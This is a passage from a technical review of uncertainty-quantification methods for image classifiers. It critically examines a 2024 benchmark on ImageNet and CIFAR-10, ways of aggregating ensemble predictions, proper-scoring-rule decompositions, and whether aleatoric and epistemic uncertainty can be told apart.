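Every image in CIFAR-10H has ratings, but the label entropies vary little. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1 on the label-uncertainty measure used in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021). Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge that the exact amount of disagreement is noisy, and also report a simpler test based only on whether the annotators were unanimous.

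Ties lower the highest possible rank correlation. If a share t of the images tie at zero and a score orders all the others perfectly, the correlation is √(1 − t³), which is 0.94 when half of the images tie and 0.70 when 80% do.

### Detecting corrupted images

For the OOD task, the researchers mixed clean ImageNet photographs with an equal number from ImageNet-C, which contains the same photographs with artificial corruptions. They used all types of corruption at severity two, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by 27%. Mahalanobis had the highest AUROC and DDU the lowest, at 0.675. The best distributional method was the shallow ensemble.

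Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that tailoring a method to its task matters more than the intuition behind the method. Their follow-up tests suggest a narrower conclusion. Mahalanobis led at severity two, but the shallow and deep ensembles overtook it at severity three, and it fell below the plain baseline at severities four and five. Every method's AUROC rose with severity because heavier corruption is easier to detect, but that of Mahalanobis rose less. Its lead at severity two therefore came largely from having been fitted on that severity. It had also been fitted on the same types of corruption, so a stricter test would fit it on some types, such as noise, and test it on others, such as blur.

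DDU's result is harder to interpret, because methods of this kind had done well in earlier OOD tests. Unlike Mahalanobis, DDU was fitted without corrupted images, uses only one layer, estimates a separate covariance for each class and does not alter the images. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

Corruption is also an imperfect proxy for epistemic uncertainty, because it can make an image more ambiguous. Mucsányi and colleagues use the human labels only up to severity two, because heavier corruption might change the annotators' votes. If it does, a purely aleatoric score should also rise on these images and so do better on the OOD test. This may partly explain the ensembles' lead from severity three onwards.

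The main OOD test also contains no unseen classes and no photographs from other sources. The ranking on corruptions may therefore be a poor guide to how well methods detect an animal species missing from the training data. The full-spectrum test of Zhang and colleagues would even penalize a detector that did well here, because that test counts corrupted images of familiar classes as familiar.

### Matching human disagreement

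On ImageNet, the rank correlation between uncertainty scores and human entropies was between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost all methods. Mucsányi and colleagues note that the highest achievable value is unknown. Ties from the unrated images alone would still allow a correlation of about 0.94, so they cannot explain most of the shortfall. The rest may come from the models, the small number of raters, or the mismatch between the raters' votes and the models' training labels.

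Mahalanobis was the exception, with a correlation near zero. The researchers count this as a strength, since an epistemic score should not respond to ambiguity, and they suggest pairing Mahalanobis with the baseline's entropy as an aleatoric score. The evidence for this pairing is limited, because the benchmark showed Mahalanobis to be the better OOD detector only at the severity it was fitted on. It also predicted the classifier's errors on clean photographs poorly. Some of those errors presumably happen because the network has not learned a class well, and a good epistemic score should be higher on them. Mahalanobis may therefore measure how damaged an image is more than how much the network has failed to learn.

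The results on CIFAR-10 differed greatly from those on ImageNet. Correctness prediction, which is trained to predict the network's errors, matched human disagreement best on average. Mucsányi and colleagues find this reasonable, because on familiar data the ambiguity of an image largely determines whether the network classifies it correctly. SWAG and loss prediction were also among the best methods on CIFAR-10, although both had done worse than the baseline on ImageNet.

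In the simpler test of whether annotators were unanimous, the order of the methods stayed the same on CIFAR-10, except for dropout, but changed on ImageNet. Most of the signal on CIFAR-10 seems to come from separating clear images from unclear ones, and little from ordering the unclear ones.

### Predicting and avoiding errors

Most methods did about as well as the plain network at predicting which answers were wrong. On ImageNet, most AUROCs were within 0.014 of the plain network's, and the newer HET-XL did not beat deep ensembles or dropout. On CIFAR-10, most were within 0.02, and the best was about 0.95.

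Label errors probably limit these scores on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. Their figures for EfficientNetV2, another classifier, imply that about 1,400 of its roughly 6,200 predictions marked wrong are correct under the new labels. The benchmark penalizes an uncertainty score for being low on such images, even though it should be low.

The two evidential methods, EDL and PostNet, predicted correctness on ImageNet clearly better than the rest. But their classifiers were less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when the researchers compared methods at similar accuracy. The less accurate classifier can have the higher AUROC, as in the earlier comparison of two classifiers on ten inputs.

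EDL and PostNet no longer stood out in selective prediction, where scores depend on accuracy. Every method except Mahalanobis had an area under the accuracy–coverage curve above 0.91 on ImageNet and above 0.99 on CIFAR-10, and few methods beat the baseline.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh also tried two versions of this metric that correct for the classifier's accuracy, and these ranked the methods quite differently. On ImageNet, rAULC correlated at 0.98 with the AUROC for correctness prediction, while E-AURC stayed close to the uncorrected area. The choice of correction therefore affects which method ranks first.

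The methods ranked differently again on calibration. The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling had much lower calibration errors on ImageNet than the baseline, but were no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Both use held-out data to adjust the probabilities so, as with Mahalanobis, the methods that did best had been fitted to something close to the task.

Mucsányi and colleagues correlated the metrics across methods and aggregators to see how far the tasks agree. The area under the accuracy–coverage curve largely followed accuracy. OOD detection correlated little with the other metrics, and the remaining metrics correlated only moderately with one another.

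On ImageNet, methods with more accurate classifiers also tended to match the human labels better, whereas on CIFAR-10 the human-label metrics formed a separate group. Mucsányi and colleagues attribute this difference to how the labels were collected. The difference fits the concern about unrated images, since a more accurate classifier should match the labels better if images on which several models agreed are counted as unanimous.

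### Uncertainty scores on damaged images

A further experiment tested whether the scores still predict errors when image quality worsens. On ImageNet, the AUROC for correctness prediction stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis, even though accuracy fell below 25% at severity five. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by a similar amount, but the AUROC fell with it. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet's great variety of photographs may prevent this fall in AUROC.

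A fixed threshold can become unsafe even if the AUROC stays constant. Suppose a system accepts answers whose uncertainty is below a fixed threshold, and that this lets through 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. At 78.5% accuracy, about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong. If accuracy drops to 25% and the two rates stay the same, 53% are wrong. In practice, the uncertainty scores should also rise on damaged images, so the system would accept fewer answers of both kinds, but the user would need to check by how much.

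The researchers also describe calibration on ImageNet as robust. EDL and the shallow ensemble became better calibrated on corrupted images, while on CIFAR-10 the shallow ensemble and the baseline became much worse calibrated. This comparison used severity one, the mildest level of corruption, so the finding may not hold at higher levels.

### Rankings that do not transfer

CIFAR-10 is a popular test bed because experiments on it take little compute. To check whether its results carry over, Mucsányi and colleagues ranked all combinations of methods and aggregators on both datasets and correlated the two rankings for each metric.

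| Metric | Kind of task | Rank correlation, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Calibration | 0.610 |
| rAULC | Selective prediction | 0.575 |
| Area under accuracy–coverage curve | Selective prediction | 0.531 |
| AUROC | Correctness prediction | 0.515 |
| Log probability | Human labels | 0.486 |
| E-AURC | Selective prediction | 0.424 |
| AUROC | OOD detection | 0.368 |
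| Log probability | Correctness prediction | 0.360 |
| Brier score | Human labels | 0.354 |
| AUROC (unanimous or not) | Human labels | 0.292 |
| Accuracy | Classification | 0.220 |
| Brier score | Correctness prediction | 0.164 |
| Rank correlation with entropy | Human labels | 0.084 |

Nine of the thirteen values are at or below 0.5, and the best method also differs on nine metrics. The conference version of the paper has slightly different numbers, such as 0.013 for the last row, but Mucsányi and colleagues reach the same count in it.

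The correlation between rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is below 0.5 for all five metrics that target a single source of uncertainty (the four that use human labels and the one for OOD detection). A researcher who chose an aleatoric score by its results on CIFAR-10 would learn almost nothing about how it ranks on ImageNet. Some changes in rank are unavoidable where methods perform almost equally, as in correctness prediction, but that task has one of the higher correlations when measured by AUROC.

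The cause of the differences in the table remains open. Dataset size may be responsible, but the ImageNet experiments also used a different architecture, a pretrained network and a different kind of human label. The methods changed somewhat too. For example, EDL uses a penalty that discourages evidence for wrong classes. At its usual strength the network could not learn ImageNet at all, so the researchers made the penalty a thousand times weaker. It is still reasonable to conclude that small-scale results need checking at the intended scale, as Mucsányi and colleagues advise.

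### Limits of the design

The 2024 benchmark used one architecture per dataset, which makes the comparison between methods cleaner but doesn't show whether their ranking would hold on another network. Galil and colleagues had found large differences in uncertainty performance between networks that used the same confidence score. Since most methods in the benchmark were within 0.014 of the baseline on correctness prediction, the choice of network may well matter more for that task than the choice of method.

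Mucsányi and colleagues chose each method's learning rate and weight decay with ten rounds of automated search, selecting the settings that gave the best AUROC for correctness prediction on held-out data. They then used the same trained models for every other task. A method might detect OOD images or match human disagreement better with other settings, but the search would not have selected them. The search also did not penalize settings that improve the AUROC at the cost of accuracy, which may have contributed to the results of the evidential methods. Mahalanobis, by contrast, had a final step fitted directly to the OOD task. The finding that specialized methods win is therefore partly a result of the design, because almost every other method had been tuned for a different task.

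Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh acknowledge that their benchmark covers only two datasets, both for classification, because they knew of no other large datasets with several human labels per input. They also acknowledge that they studied mainly networks that had finished training on plenty of data. Networks trained on little data may have more left to learn, so an epistemic score could behave differently on them. An appendix repeats part of the analysis with 10% and 50% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

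## Reducing a predicted distribution to one number: the choice of aggregator

The rankings in the 2024 benchmark depend on the aggregator as well as the network. Two aggregators applied to the same ensemble's predictions can rank the images in opposite orders.

### Eleven formulas

Mucsányi and colleagues define eleven aggregators. Several of them start from an average of the M predictions, either the ordinary mean p̄ or a central prediction p̃, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

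$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m \qquad\qquad \tilde p = \text{softmax}\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln p_m\Bigr)$$

The central prediction gives a class a low probability if any member gives it a very low one. For example, if two members predict (0.98, 0.02) and (0.5, 0.5), the ordinary mean is (0.74, 0.26) and the central prediction is (0.875, 0.125).

The table applies the formulas to the two inputs from the earlier ensemble example. On input A the members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and on input B both predict (0.6, 0.4). H is the entropy, C is the number of classes, Var is the variance across members, and z is a member's outputs before the softmax. KL(p ∥ q) = Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when p = q.

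| Group | Score | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Entropy of the mean | $H(\bar p)$ | 0.693 | 0.673 |
| Entropy | Entropy of the central prediction | $H(\tilde p)$ | 0.693 | 0.673 |
| Entropy | Mean entropy | $\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)$ | 0.325 | 0.673 |
| Maximum probability | One minus the maximum of the mean | $1-\max_k \bar p_k$ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Maximum probability | One minus the maximum of the central prediction | $1-\max_k \tilde p_k$ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
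| Maximum probability | One minus the mean maximum | $1-\frac1M\sum_m \max_k p_{m,k}$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Disagreement | Mutual information | $H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)$ | 0.368 | 0 |
| Disagreement | Divergence from the central prediction | $\frac1M\sum_m \text{KL}(\tilde p \parallel p_m)$ | 0.511 | 0 |
| Disagreement | Variance of the raw outputs | $\frac1C\sum_k \text{Var}_m(z_{m,k})$ | 1.207 | 0 |
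| Disagreement | Variance of the probabilities | $\frac1C\sum_k \text{Var}_m(p_{m,k})$ | 0.16 | 0 |
| Evidence | Dempster–Shafer value | $C/S$ | – | – |

Eight of the ten computed scores are higher for input A, but the mean entropy and one minus the members' average maximum probability are higher for input B. On input A, each member is confident in a different class. Averaging the members' separate uncertainties preserves that confidence, whereas averaging their predictions first cancels it. A system that could answer only one input would therefore choose B if it used one minus the maximum of the averaged prediction, but A if it used one minus the average maximum. The variance of the raw outputs is computed by assuming that these outputs equal the log probabilities.

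The Dempster–Shafer value comes from evidential networks. It is the number of classes divided by S, the total evidence plus one unit per class. In the earlier ten-class example, 40 units of evidence give a score of 10/50 = 0.2, and no evidence gives 1. For other networks, Mucsányi and colleagues use the exponentials of the raw outputs as evidence. The table has no values for this score because the probabilities do not determine it. Adding ln 10 to every raw output leaves the probabilities unchanged but multiplies the evidence by ten. With two classes whose exponentials sum to 1, this would lower the score from 2/3 to 1/6.

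Mucsányi and colleagues mention up to fourteen aggregators but do not explain the count. The difference probably comes from a longer list in the same appendix, which adds three terms from a second formula, the Bregman decomposition. With p* as the true label distribution, these are the entropy of p*, the average cross-entropy between p* and the members' predictions, and a bias term, KL(p* ∥ p̃). All three require p*, so a deployed model could not compute them. The researchers also cannot have used the entropy of p* as a score in their test against human disagreement, because it is the reference for that test. Every distributional method would have matched it perfectly, and on ImageNet none came close.

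### Where the prescribed formulas fell short

The literature usually assigns each aggregator to one kind of uncertainty. Scores based on an averaged prediction are supposed to measure predictive uncertainty, averages of the members' own uncertainties to measure aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement among members to measure epistemic uncertainty. If so, disagreement scores should be the best OOD detectors.

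In the 2024 benchmark, scores based on disagreement between predictions were often worse than other scores at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. For the GP method on ImageNet, mean entropy detected corrupted photographs clearly better than mutual information or the divergence from the central prediction. For dropout, the disagreement scores did about as well as the others on mild corruptions but fell behind as severity increased. Across the distributional methods, the aleatoric part of the entropy decomposition was almost always a better OOD detector than the epistemic part. The epistemic part matched human disagreement notably well.

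The ambiguity that corruption adds to a photograph may explain some of this, because it can raise the mean entropy without creating any disagreement.

The best aggregator also varied by method. In correctness prediction, disagreement scores were among the worst for deep ensembles, as expected on familiar images. For HET-XL, they did as well as the scores meant for predictive uncertainty, and the choice of aggregator mattered much less overall.

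The shallow ensemble, the best distributional method for OOD detection, shows how much the choice of aggregator can matter. When Mucsányi and colleagues restricted it to the two parts of the entropy decomposition, its OOD detection and agreement with human labels fell to the level of the plain network on ImageNet, and to that level or below on CIFAR-10. Its members share everything except their output layers, so their predictions may differ too little. On the CIFAR-10 test images, their average mutual information was 0.000 to three decimals, compared with 0.037 for the deep ensemble. Very small values can still rank images correctly, so this is only a possible explanation.

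### Reporting each method at its best

Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the aggregator by performance, like any other setting, and they report each distributional method with its best aggregator for each task. This removes a confounder, because papers that introduce a method often recommend one aggregator, and a poor recommendation could make a good method look bad, as the shallow ensemble's results suggest.

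The practice also favours methods with more aggregators to choose from. Suppose a deterministic method has a single score with an AUROC of 0.73, and a distributional method has several aggregators with AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.74. The distributional method ranks higher in the benchmark, but a user who picked the wrong aggregator would get worse results from it than from the deterministic method.

The paper doesn't say whether the researchers made this choice on validation images, as they did for learning rates, or on the test results. Chance should add little to the best of eleven AUROCs when the test set has thousands of images. It matters more that choosing an aggregator for OOD detection requires OOD examples, whether from validation or test data. The distributional methods may therefore have had some of the advantage that Mahalanobis got from fitting its layer weights on such examples, although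 choosing among eleven formulas allows less fitting than a regression.

Users who have no OOD examples or human labels cannot select the best of the eleven aggregators in this way, so the results of one fixed aggregator are a better guide for them than the best aggregator's results.

### Deriving the score from the loss

One can derive a score from the task instead of trying every formula. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) starts from the loss used to grade predictions. The loss must be a proper scoring rule, which means that predicting the true probabilities minimizes the expected loss. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) presents a similar framework, developed independently. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (Kotelevskii, Kondratyev and colleagues,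 2025) is a later, extended version of that paper.

Let L(q, p) be the expected loss from predicting q when the labels follow p. For an ensemble, the derivation gives

$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m L(\bar p, p_m)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m L(p_m, p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m \bigl[L(\bar p, p_m)-L(p_m, p_m)\bigr]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The formula treats each member's prediction in turn as the true distribution. The total is the average loss from predicting p̄. The aleatoric part is the loss that would remain if one knew the true distribution, and the epistemic part is the loss that knowing it would remove.

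Three common losses give the scores below. The log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, and the zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The index ĉ marks the class with the highest mean probability.

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $H(\bar p)$ | $\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)$ | $\frac1M\sum_m \text{KL}(p_m \parallel \bar p)$ | 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368 | 0.673 = 0.673 + 0 |
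| Brier | $1-\sum_k \bar p_k^2$ | $\frac1M\sum_m (1-\sum_k p_{m,k}^2)$ | $\frac1M\sum_m\sum_k(\bar p_k-p_{m,k})^2$ | 0.50 = 0.18 + 0.32 | 0.48 = 0.48 + 0 |
| Zero-one | $1-\max_k \bar p_k$ | $1-\frac1M\sum_m \max_k p_{m,k}$ | $\frac1M\sum_m(\max_k p_{m,k}-p_{m,\hat c})$ | 0.5 = 0.1 + 0.4 | 0.4 = 0.4 + 0 |

Many of the benchmark's aggregators reappear here. The log loss gives the entropy decomposition. The epistemic part of the Brier score is the number of classes times the variance of the probabilities, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the variance.

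The epistemic part of the zero-one loss is not among the eleven aggregators. It is 0 whenever all members favour the same class, however much their probabilities differ. For example, if two members predict (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01), it is 0, while the mutual information is 0.188.

For selective prediction, Hofman and colleagues prove that answering inputs in order of increasing expected loss minimises the area under the risk–coverage curve, where the risk is the average loss over the answered inputs. The first input answered counts towards this average at every coverage level, while the last counts only at full coverage. With four inputs, the weights from first to last are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. The model's estimate of the expected loss is the total uncertainty for the loss that the task uses.

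With three or more classes, the choice of loss can change how images rank by uncertainty. Suppose the mean prediction is (0.5, 0.5, 0) for one image and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for another. The expected error rates are 0.5 and 0.4, but the entropies are 0.693 and 0.950. A system should therefore abstain on the first image if it is graded on wrong answers, and on the second if it is graded on the log loss. With only two classes, all three total scores give the same ranking.

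Hofman and colleagues tested this with a random forest of 20 decision trees on CoverType, a dataset for predicting forest type from terrain features. Matching the score to the loss worked best, most visibly for the zero-one loss, and total uncertainty worked better than either of its parts. On CIFAR-10 the choice of loss made almost no difference. The two most probable classes held 98.9% of the probability on average, so most images were effectively two-class problems. The researchers also question the common practice of grading aleatoric and epistemic scores by selective prediction, because total uncertainty is the right criterion for that task.

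The results of Kotelevskii and Panov on predicting a classifier's errors mostly agree. When they averaged the AUROC over several versions of each score, total uncertainty came within 0.002 of the best on four of five datasets. On the fifth, which they made by leaving out classes, the aleatoric part scored 0.937 and total uncertainty 0.911. The epistemic part did worst on noisy labels. On CIFAR-100 with some labels shuffled, it had an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.826 for the aleatoric part.

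Kotelevskii and Panov also trained ensembles of 20 networks with different losses. Uncertainty scores derived from the training loss gave consistently good results, while scores derived from a different loss sometimes did poorly. A practitioner may therefore have to choose between a score that matches the training loss and one that matches the task. For example, classifiers usually train on the log loss, since the zero-one loss is not differentiable, but users often care about the error rate.

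The proof concerns the true expected loss, which an ensemble can only estimate. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) makes this gap explicit by including a third term in its decomposition, a bias that compares the mean prediction with the true distribution. For the log loss, the bias is KL(p̄ ∥ p*). In the earlier example where all members make the same mistake (input B with true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9), it is 0.751 nats and cannot be computed from the members' predictions alone.

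In practice, uncertainty scores may still be high where the bias is large. Mucsányi and colleagues computed their own bias term from the human labels for ImageNet, and most methods' scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.8 with it. An aggregator that theory does not recommend could therefore work better than the matched one on a particular dataset.

The approach also extends beyond classification. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) applies it to numerical predictions, with losses such as the squared error. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) scores a language model's answer by its expected loss under the metric used to grade it. This score was the best or competitive in most comparisons on tasks such as question answering and translation.

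### Tasks without a matching loss

The proof does not apply to OOD detection because that task does not evaluate the classifier's predictions. Hofman and colleagues compared the three epistemic scores by experiment. Mutual information had the highest AUROC in all 23 combinations of method and datasets, though its margin over the Brier version was often small. With an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.860 for mutual information, 0.852 for the Brier version and 0.762 for the zero-one version. But with dropout on ImageNet and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, it was 0.969 for mutual information, 0.580 for the Brier version and 0.857 for the zero-one version.

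This shows that mutual information is the best of three epistemic scores, but the comparison did not include total or aleatoric scores. Kotelevskii and Panov did compare all three kinds. Their AUROCs are averages over several versions of each score:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred CIFAR-10 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blurred CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
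| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.945 | 0.933 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.854 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blurred CIFAR-100 | 0.714 | 0.776 | 0.742 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.794 | 0.727 | 0.793 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.849 | 0.740 | 0.846 |

Epistemic scores did best when the unfamiliar images were blurred versions of the training classes, but usually did worse than aleatoric scores when the classes were new. Kotelevskii and Panov suggest that this is because the classifier has no valid answer to give for an image from a new class. If a classifier for cats and dogs receives a picture of a pigeon, there are no true probabilities of "cat" and "dog" to compare its prediction with, so the epistemic part has no clear meaning. They recommend total uncertainty when the kind of unfamiliar data is unknown, and in the table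 it is never the worst of the three scores.

Their explanation does not fit the 2024 benchmark, where aleatoric scores usually performed better even though the corrupted photographs showed familiar classes. The experiments differ in several ways that could matter, including the number of ensemble members and the types of corruption. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, by Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2025), classifies the scores partly by which model makes the prediction, for example a single network or an average over many. They found that matching the score to this model is important on familiar data, and they too report that epistemic scores have limits on unfamiliar data.

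In active learning, the zero-one version gave the lowest test error on all the datasets in Hofman and colleagues' main comparison. They used dropout networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and several sets of medical images, and selected images to label by their epistemic scores. On handwritten digits, they started with 100 labelled images and added 100 in each of 50 rounds. They suggest that a new label is most informative when the members predict different classes. If all members already predict the same class, the label will probably only confirm it, even if their probabilities differ widely.

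The same property may explain why the zero-one version does poorly in OOD detection. It is 0 for every image on which the members agree about the top class, so it cannot rank those images. The active learning result also has a narrow scope, because the experiments compared only epistemic scores and measured success only by error rate.

### Combining several scores

If no single score is best for every task, a system could use several at once. Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport*, put each input's scores into a vector and rank the vectors. In their motivating example, one minus the highest softmax probability predicts errors well and the Mahalanobis distance detects OOD inputs well, but neither does well at both.

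Simply adding the scores would often fail because their scales differ. Mucsányi and colleagues note that DDU's density score is usually much larger than its entropy score, so the sum is a poor measure of predictive uncertainty.

Kotelevskii and colleagues use optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving one set of points onto another at the lowest total cost. They compute the score vectors for a calibration set of familiar inputs, which need no labels, and rescale each score to a common range. They then match these vectors to a fixed cloud of reference points r₁ to r_n, with squared distance as the cost and an extra term that makes the matching smoother and faster to compute. A new input with score vector s gets a position R in the reference cloud:

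$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, r_j, \qquad w_j \propto v_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert s-r_j\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The factors v_j come from the matching, and ε controls its smoothness. The combined uncertainty score is the distance of R from the origin of the reference space.

R is a weighted average of the reference points, so it always lies within the region they span. Without a correction, the method would pull extreme OOD inputs back towards the middle and make them look less uncertain. It therefore adds artificial calibration points at five times the highest value each score takes on familiar data. With two scores scaled to a maximum of 1, these points are (5, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 5). For m scores, the method adds 2^m − 1 points, so ten scores would need 1,023.

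In a toy problem, Kotelevskii and colleagues placed ten clusters of points, one per class, around a circle. The entropy of the predictions was high where clusters met, and the Mahalanobis distance was high far from the data. The combined score was high in both places. They also report that the combined score gave robust results on images and text, even when one of its components performed poorly.

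This method needs no OOD examples, unlike selecting the best aggregator for each task, but someone still has to choose which scores go into the vector. The combined score is high for both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, so a user cannot tell from it whether more labels would help.

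## Testing separation by the correlation between the two estimates

Deciding whether to pay for more labels requires separate aleatoric and epistemic scores. Mucsányi and colleagues tested whether existing methods provide them by measuring how similarly the two scores rank the same images. They found nearly identical rankings and concluded that the methods fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The main objection is that even perfect scores would rank images similarly if the ambiguous images are also the ones a network has learned least about.

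### Four conditions

Mucsányi and colleagues consider two estimates for each input, u_a for aleatoric and u_e for epistemic uncertainty, and the corresponding true quantities, U_a and U_e. They call the estimates disentangled if four conditions hold:

1. u_a has a low rank correlation with U_e.
2. u_e has a low rank correlation with U_a.
3. u_a has a high rank correlation with U_a.
4. u_e has a high rank correlation with U_e.

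The definition needs both pairs of conditions. Random numbers satisfy conditions 1 and 2, and one good score for total uncertainty, used as both estimates, could come close to satisfying conditions 3 and 4. The definition sets no thresholds for "low" and "high".

Human labels serve as a proxy for U_a. U_e is defined as the amount by which predictions would vary if the network were retrained many times on new datasets from the same source. Such retraining is impossible in practice, so OOD detection serves as a proxy for U_e.

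The correlation between u_a and u_e is easier to compute because it doesn't require the true aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. If the two estimates rank the images almost identically, anything that correlates with one also correlates with the other. So if the aleatoric estimate met condition 3, the epistemic estimate would break condition 2. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore treat a low enough correlation as necessary for disentanglement, but not sufficient.

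They use Spearman's rank correlation because it detects any relationship in which one score rises with the other. If one score were always the square of the other, the rank correlation would be exactly 1. Pearson's correlation, which measures only how close a relationship is to a straight line, would be lower.

### Nearly identical rankings

On ImageNet, the two parts of the entropy decomposition had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve distributional methods. On CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve had a correlation of at least 0.93 in the preprint and at least 0.88 in the conference version by Mucsányi and colleagues. The exception was the shallow ensemble, whose members hardly disagree. For the evidential network EDL, the correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.9993.

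The result did not depend much on the formula. The correlations on CIFAR-10 remained strong when the variance of the probabilities replaced mutual information, and another decomposition gave similar values on both datasets. The relationship was often nearly linear, with the evidential network PostNet a notable exception.

They also tested whether the estimates would separate on corrupted images, which should raise epistemic uncertainty. On ImageNet, the correlations fell only slightly at the two mildest levels of corruption. On CIFAR-10, they did not fall, and the correlation for the shallow ensemble rose.

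The similar rankings are relevant to the earlier finding that aleatoric estimates usually beat epistemic ones at OOD detection. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, describes that result more cautiously, reporting that the two estimates performed about equally at both OOD detection and predicting human disagreement.

Mucsányi and colleagues attribute the result to the high correlations, but these can explain only part of it. Two scores with identical rankings would have identical AUROCs, so similarity alone cannot give the aleatoric score the higher AUROC.

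### How the formulas contribute

Some of the correlation follows from the arithmetic of the entropy decomposition. The two parts are non-negative and sum to the total, so if the total is 0.01 nats, neither part can exceed 0.01. If the network is confident about most images in a dataset, both parts are therefore small on those images.

The softmax function adds a second link. Suppose two ensemble members classify three images into two classes, and the gap between a member's raw outputs for the two classes always differs by 2 between the members:

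| Gaps in raw outputs | Probabilities of the first class | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.582 | 0.111 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.953 and 0.731 | 0.387 | 0.050 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.993 and 0.953 | 0.116 | 0.009 |

The members' raw outputs differ by the same amount each time. But softmax compresses differences between confident predictions, so the epistemic part falls together with the aleatoric part, and their rank correlation is 1. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest a similar cause, noting that both estimates come from the same raw outputs, which limits how differently they can behave.

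For very ambiguous images, the formula has the opposite effect. With two classes, the total cannot exceed 0.693 nats, so if the aleatoric part is 0.6, the epistemic part can be at most 0.093, however little the network has learned about the image.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues had already criticized the entropy decomposition on theoretical grounds in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2023). They argued that mean entropy and mutual information behave incoherently as measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and questioned whether total uncertainty should be split into a sum of the two.

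With no evidence, the two-class evidential network cannot distinguish a coin toss from an unfamiliar Swahili word, so it has no basis for estimating how much of its uncertainty is aleatoric. The formula nevertheless returns an aleatoric part of 0.5 nats. This objection to the formula holds even where the two parts have a low correlation.

### When the true quantities are correlated

The objection to the correlation test is based on the possibility that U_a and U_e are themselves correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues accept this for ImageNet. Ambiguous images are rarer there than clear ones, so a network has fewer of them to learn from, and its epistemic uncertainty should be higher on them too.

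The second premise is that perfect estimates rank inputs exactly as the true quantities do. Perfect estimates would therefore have the same correlation as the true quantities. If U_a and U_e had a correlation of 0.8, perfect estimates of them would too, and a benchmark that treated 0.8 as a failure would reject them. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the estimates failed unless the true correlation is also known. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a theorem with a similar conclusion, that valid estimates are necessarily highly correlated on complex datasets where noise and epistemic difficulty occur together.

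The four conditions also come into conflict. A perfect aleatoric estimate satisfies condition 3, but it has the same correlation with U_e as U_a does, so it breaks condition 1 if that correlation is high. An imperfect estimate has more room. Let a be its correlation with U_a, and let ρ be the correlation between U_a and U_e. Its correlation with U_e must then be at least

$$a\rho-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-\rho^2)}$$

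For an estimate with a = 0.9, this minimum is 0.46 if ρ is 0.8, but only 0.02 if ρ is 0.45. The conditions are thus nearly compatible when the true quantities are moderately correlated and clearly incompatible when they are strongly correlated. How strong the objection is depends on ρ for the dataset.

### Noise, spread and bias

Mucsányi and colleagues estimate ρ with the Bregman decomposition, which splits a model's expected loss into three terms. It works for a family of losses that includes the squared error and the log loss. For the log loss and an ensemble of M members, it reads

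$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m \text{CE}(p^*,p_m)}_{\text{expected loss}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m \text{KL}(\tilde p\parallel p_m)}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(p^*\parallel\tilde p)}_{\text{bias}}$$

Here p* is the true label distribution, p̃ is the central prediction, and CE is the cross-entropy, the average log loss of a member's prediction when the labels follow p*. The noise is the loss that would remain if the prediction were p* itself. The spread measures how far the members' predictions are from p̃, and the bias measures how far p̃ is from p*.

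The table applies the formula to the two inputs from the earlier ensemble example, with assumed true probabilities:

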